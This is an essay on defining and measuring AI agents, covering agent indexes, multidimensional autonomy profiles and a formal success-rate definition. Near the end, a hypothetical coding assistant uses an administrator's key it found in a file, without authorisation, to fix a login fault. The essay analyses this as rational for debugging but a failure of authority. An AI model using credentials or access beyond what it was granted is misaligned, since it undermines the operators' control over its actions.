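Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) needed to decide which products to include in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of AI agents. They looked for a combination of four properties, without choosing among existing definitions or offering a new one. The properties were reaching a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, acting as if in pursuit of an objective, and planning over many steps. They left out systems with no more agency than ChatGPT-4o, as well as tools too narrow to take on a variety of tasks. The resulting list had 67 systems, only 13 of which had a public safety policy.

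The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), made the criteria easier to test. A system must reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. It must also reach a middle level on the autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which runs from the user as operator to the user as observer. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work by writing code, while GitHub Copilot did not because Staufer and colleagues considered it a coding-only tool. They included 30 systems and found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four.

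Criteria like these make it possible to count systems, but the counts are comparable only within one edition of the index. About 19% of the systems in the first index had a public safety policy, whereas half of those in the second referred to a safety framework. This difference doesn't show that developers became more open, because the selection of systems also changed. The first index included 18 academic projects, while the second required systems to have either wide public interest or a major developer, and large companies are more likely to publish such documents.

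Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the yes-or-no question with a profile. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. They give profiles of four systems, all of which now have more capable successors:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
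| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so a single ranking would lose information that a regulator needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match each of these four dimensions to a different safeguard. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and more efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check that a system is doing what people want, and general systems may need rules that apply across several industries.

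Profiles also help with experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a study that varied only the AI's autonomy in its scenarios and held the other three dimensions constant. If the researchers had compared "agents" with "non-agents", they couldn't have told which difference affected people's judgements.

The ratings depend on judgement, however. Level 3 for goal complexity requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3, although they say it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough. They also note that a model's profile can change a great deal when it gains tools or memory, so a rating applies to a particular deployment.

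Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, wanted a definition they could use in a proof. They define an agent by its failure rate δ and its maximum goal depth n, which is the number of subgoals it can be asked to achieve in sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

Suppose a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this one must succeed at least 60% of the time.

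The definition doesn't require the agent to satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Richens and colleagues left these out because current systems violate them, so a theorem that assumed them wouldn't apply to those systems. Without them, they could still prove that anyone who can query such an agent can reconstruct how its environment works. They give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first move reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices provide an estimate of the probability p that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

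√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals in sequence, and at most 0.025 for one that can handle 1,001. An agent that only pursues immediate results need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition with a δ below 1. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error when the agents did well on average. The theorem covers only environments the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered information to plan.

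This definition would be useless for the index, because nobody knows how often the best possible agent would succeed at booking a holiday. But the index's test of three tool calls wouldn't have supported a proof.

### The case for one definition

Bent argues that loose use of "agent" is already doing damage. In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that the word might become a "noise term, subject to both abuse and misuse". One form of misuse is equivocation. An author might call a product an agent because it uses tools, then warn that agents seek power. But arguments that agents seek power often assume a system that maximises expected utility. Each claim may be defensible, but it doesn't follow that the product will seek power.

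Results also become hard to compare. Bent describes two papers on "agents" from the same AI conference. One linked several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents by reinforcement learning for tasks such as hide and seek. Benchmarks for agents likewise test whichever abilities their designers had in mind. Lassiter and Bent (2026) add in *Defining AI Agents* that leading companies define agents differently. OpenAI describes them as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that pays a bill every month might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

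Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026), in which users were unsure what agents could do and hesitated to instruct them in case the agents did too much. This is evidence of confusion about products, but it doesn't show that competing definitions caused it, since people can misjudge a product whatever experts call it.

The legal objection is more serious. A company has to know whether a law covers a product before releasing it. If courts and regulators chose definitions case by case, they could treat similar products differently, and companies would argue for whichever definition exempted them. Bent reports that one advocacy group's definitions have already reached people working on public policy.

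These are good reasons to state a definition, but not all of them are reasons to have only one. An author who defines "agent" and keeps to the definition can't equivocate, and a law can define the term for its own purposes. Bent's proposal is also less universal than the paper's title suggests. Bent uses "agenticness" for the technical properties of AI systems, deliberately leaves the philosophical concept of agency alone, and grades systems that meet the minimum requirements on five dimensions.

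Lassiter and Bent's compendium collects ways to measure those five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. For tool use, one index gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven best uses, two misuses and one ignored tool would score (7 − 2 − 0.5)/10 = 0.45. For navigation, a common measure multiplies success by the shortest route's length divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5.

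Shared measures like these make results easier to compare, but the results still need interpreting. If the robot had no map, half marks may reflect missing information rather than a poor choice.

The best argument against working definitions is that papers using different ones are hard to compare, even when each definition is clear. Researchers should therefore reuse an existing definition unless their purpose requires a change, as Staufer and colleagues did when they took much of their account of agency from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Within a single field, researchers may well be right to accept a definition that fits some systems badly if it gives them a shared benchmark.

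### What a working definition must state

A working definition for judging an AI system needs five parts. The system boundary separates the system from its environment. The goal is what the evaluator judges the system by, and the bounds are the limits the system works under. The standard of choice is the rule for ranking options, such as maximising expected utility. The comparison class is the set of alternatives against which the evaluator compares the system's actions. A reference frame, in Abel and colleagues' sense, fixes the boundary and the tests for agency, but a verdict on rationality also needs the other parts.

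Suppose a coding assistant can run up to 30 commands to repair a fault that stops customers logging in. It finds an administrator's key in a settings file. With the key, it has a 90% chance of repairing the fault and needs 10 commands. Without the key, it would have to build a test copy of the customer database, which would take 25 commands and give it an 80% chance. Its instructions don't mention keys, and nobody has authorised it to use one. It uses the key and repairs the fault.

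A developer who is debugging the assistant and a regulator who is deciding whether it is safe to sell could fill in the entries like this:

| | Debugging | Regulating |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The model and its instructions | The whole product, including its permissions and any human approval |
| Goal | Repair the fault | Repair the fault without exceeding the assistant's authority |
| Bounds | 30 commands, and the files it can read | The same, but they don't excuse a breach of authority |
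| Standard of choice | The highest expected score, with 100 points for a repair and 1 point off per command | The same, after ruling out unauthorised actions |
| Comparison class | Every method that the assistant could have used | Every authorised method |
| Verdict | It chose well | It failed |

Using the key has an expected score of 80 (0.9 × 100 − 10), and building the copy has an expected score of 55 (0.8 × 100 − 25), so the assistant made the right choice by the developer's standard. The developer should therefore remove the key from the file and add the missing restriction to the instructions, rather than look for a flaw in the assistant's reasoning. The regulator rules out using the key from the start. Foster makes the same distinction between capability and authority, noting that being able to delete a database doesn't authorise an agent to do so.

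Both verdicts can be true, just as a driver can choose the fastest route and still break the speed limit. They would conflict only if the developer and the regulator shortened them to "rational" and "irrational".

Verdicts about agency can differ in the same way. If the assistant could only suggest edits for a programmer to make, it would fail the index's requirement that an agent can change things on a computer, so a regulator who adopted that requirement would exclude the assistant. But a developer trying to explain a series of odd suggestions might find it useful to ask what goal they served.

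A working definition can also be bad. If a law applied only to systems that make three tool calls on their own, a developer could avoid it by combining three tools into one. Evaluators should publish every entry before the test, not just the bounds, and critics should be free to argue that the entries don't suit the purpose. But if two evaluators agree on all five entries and on the facts, and still reach opposite verdicts, one of them has made a mistake.
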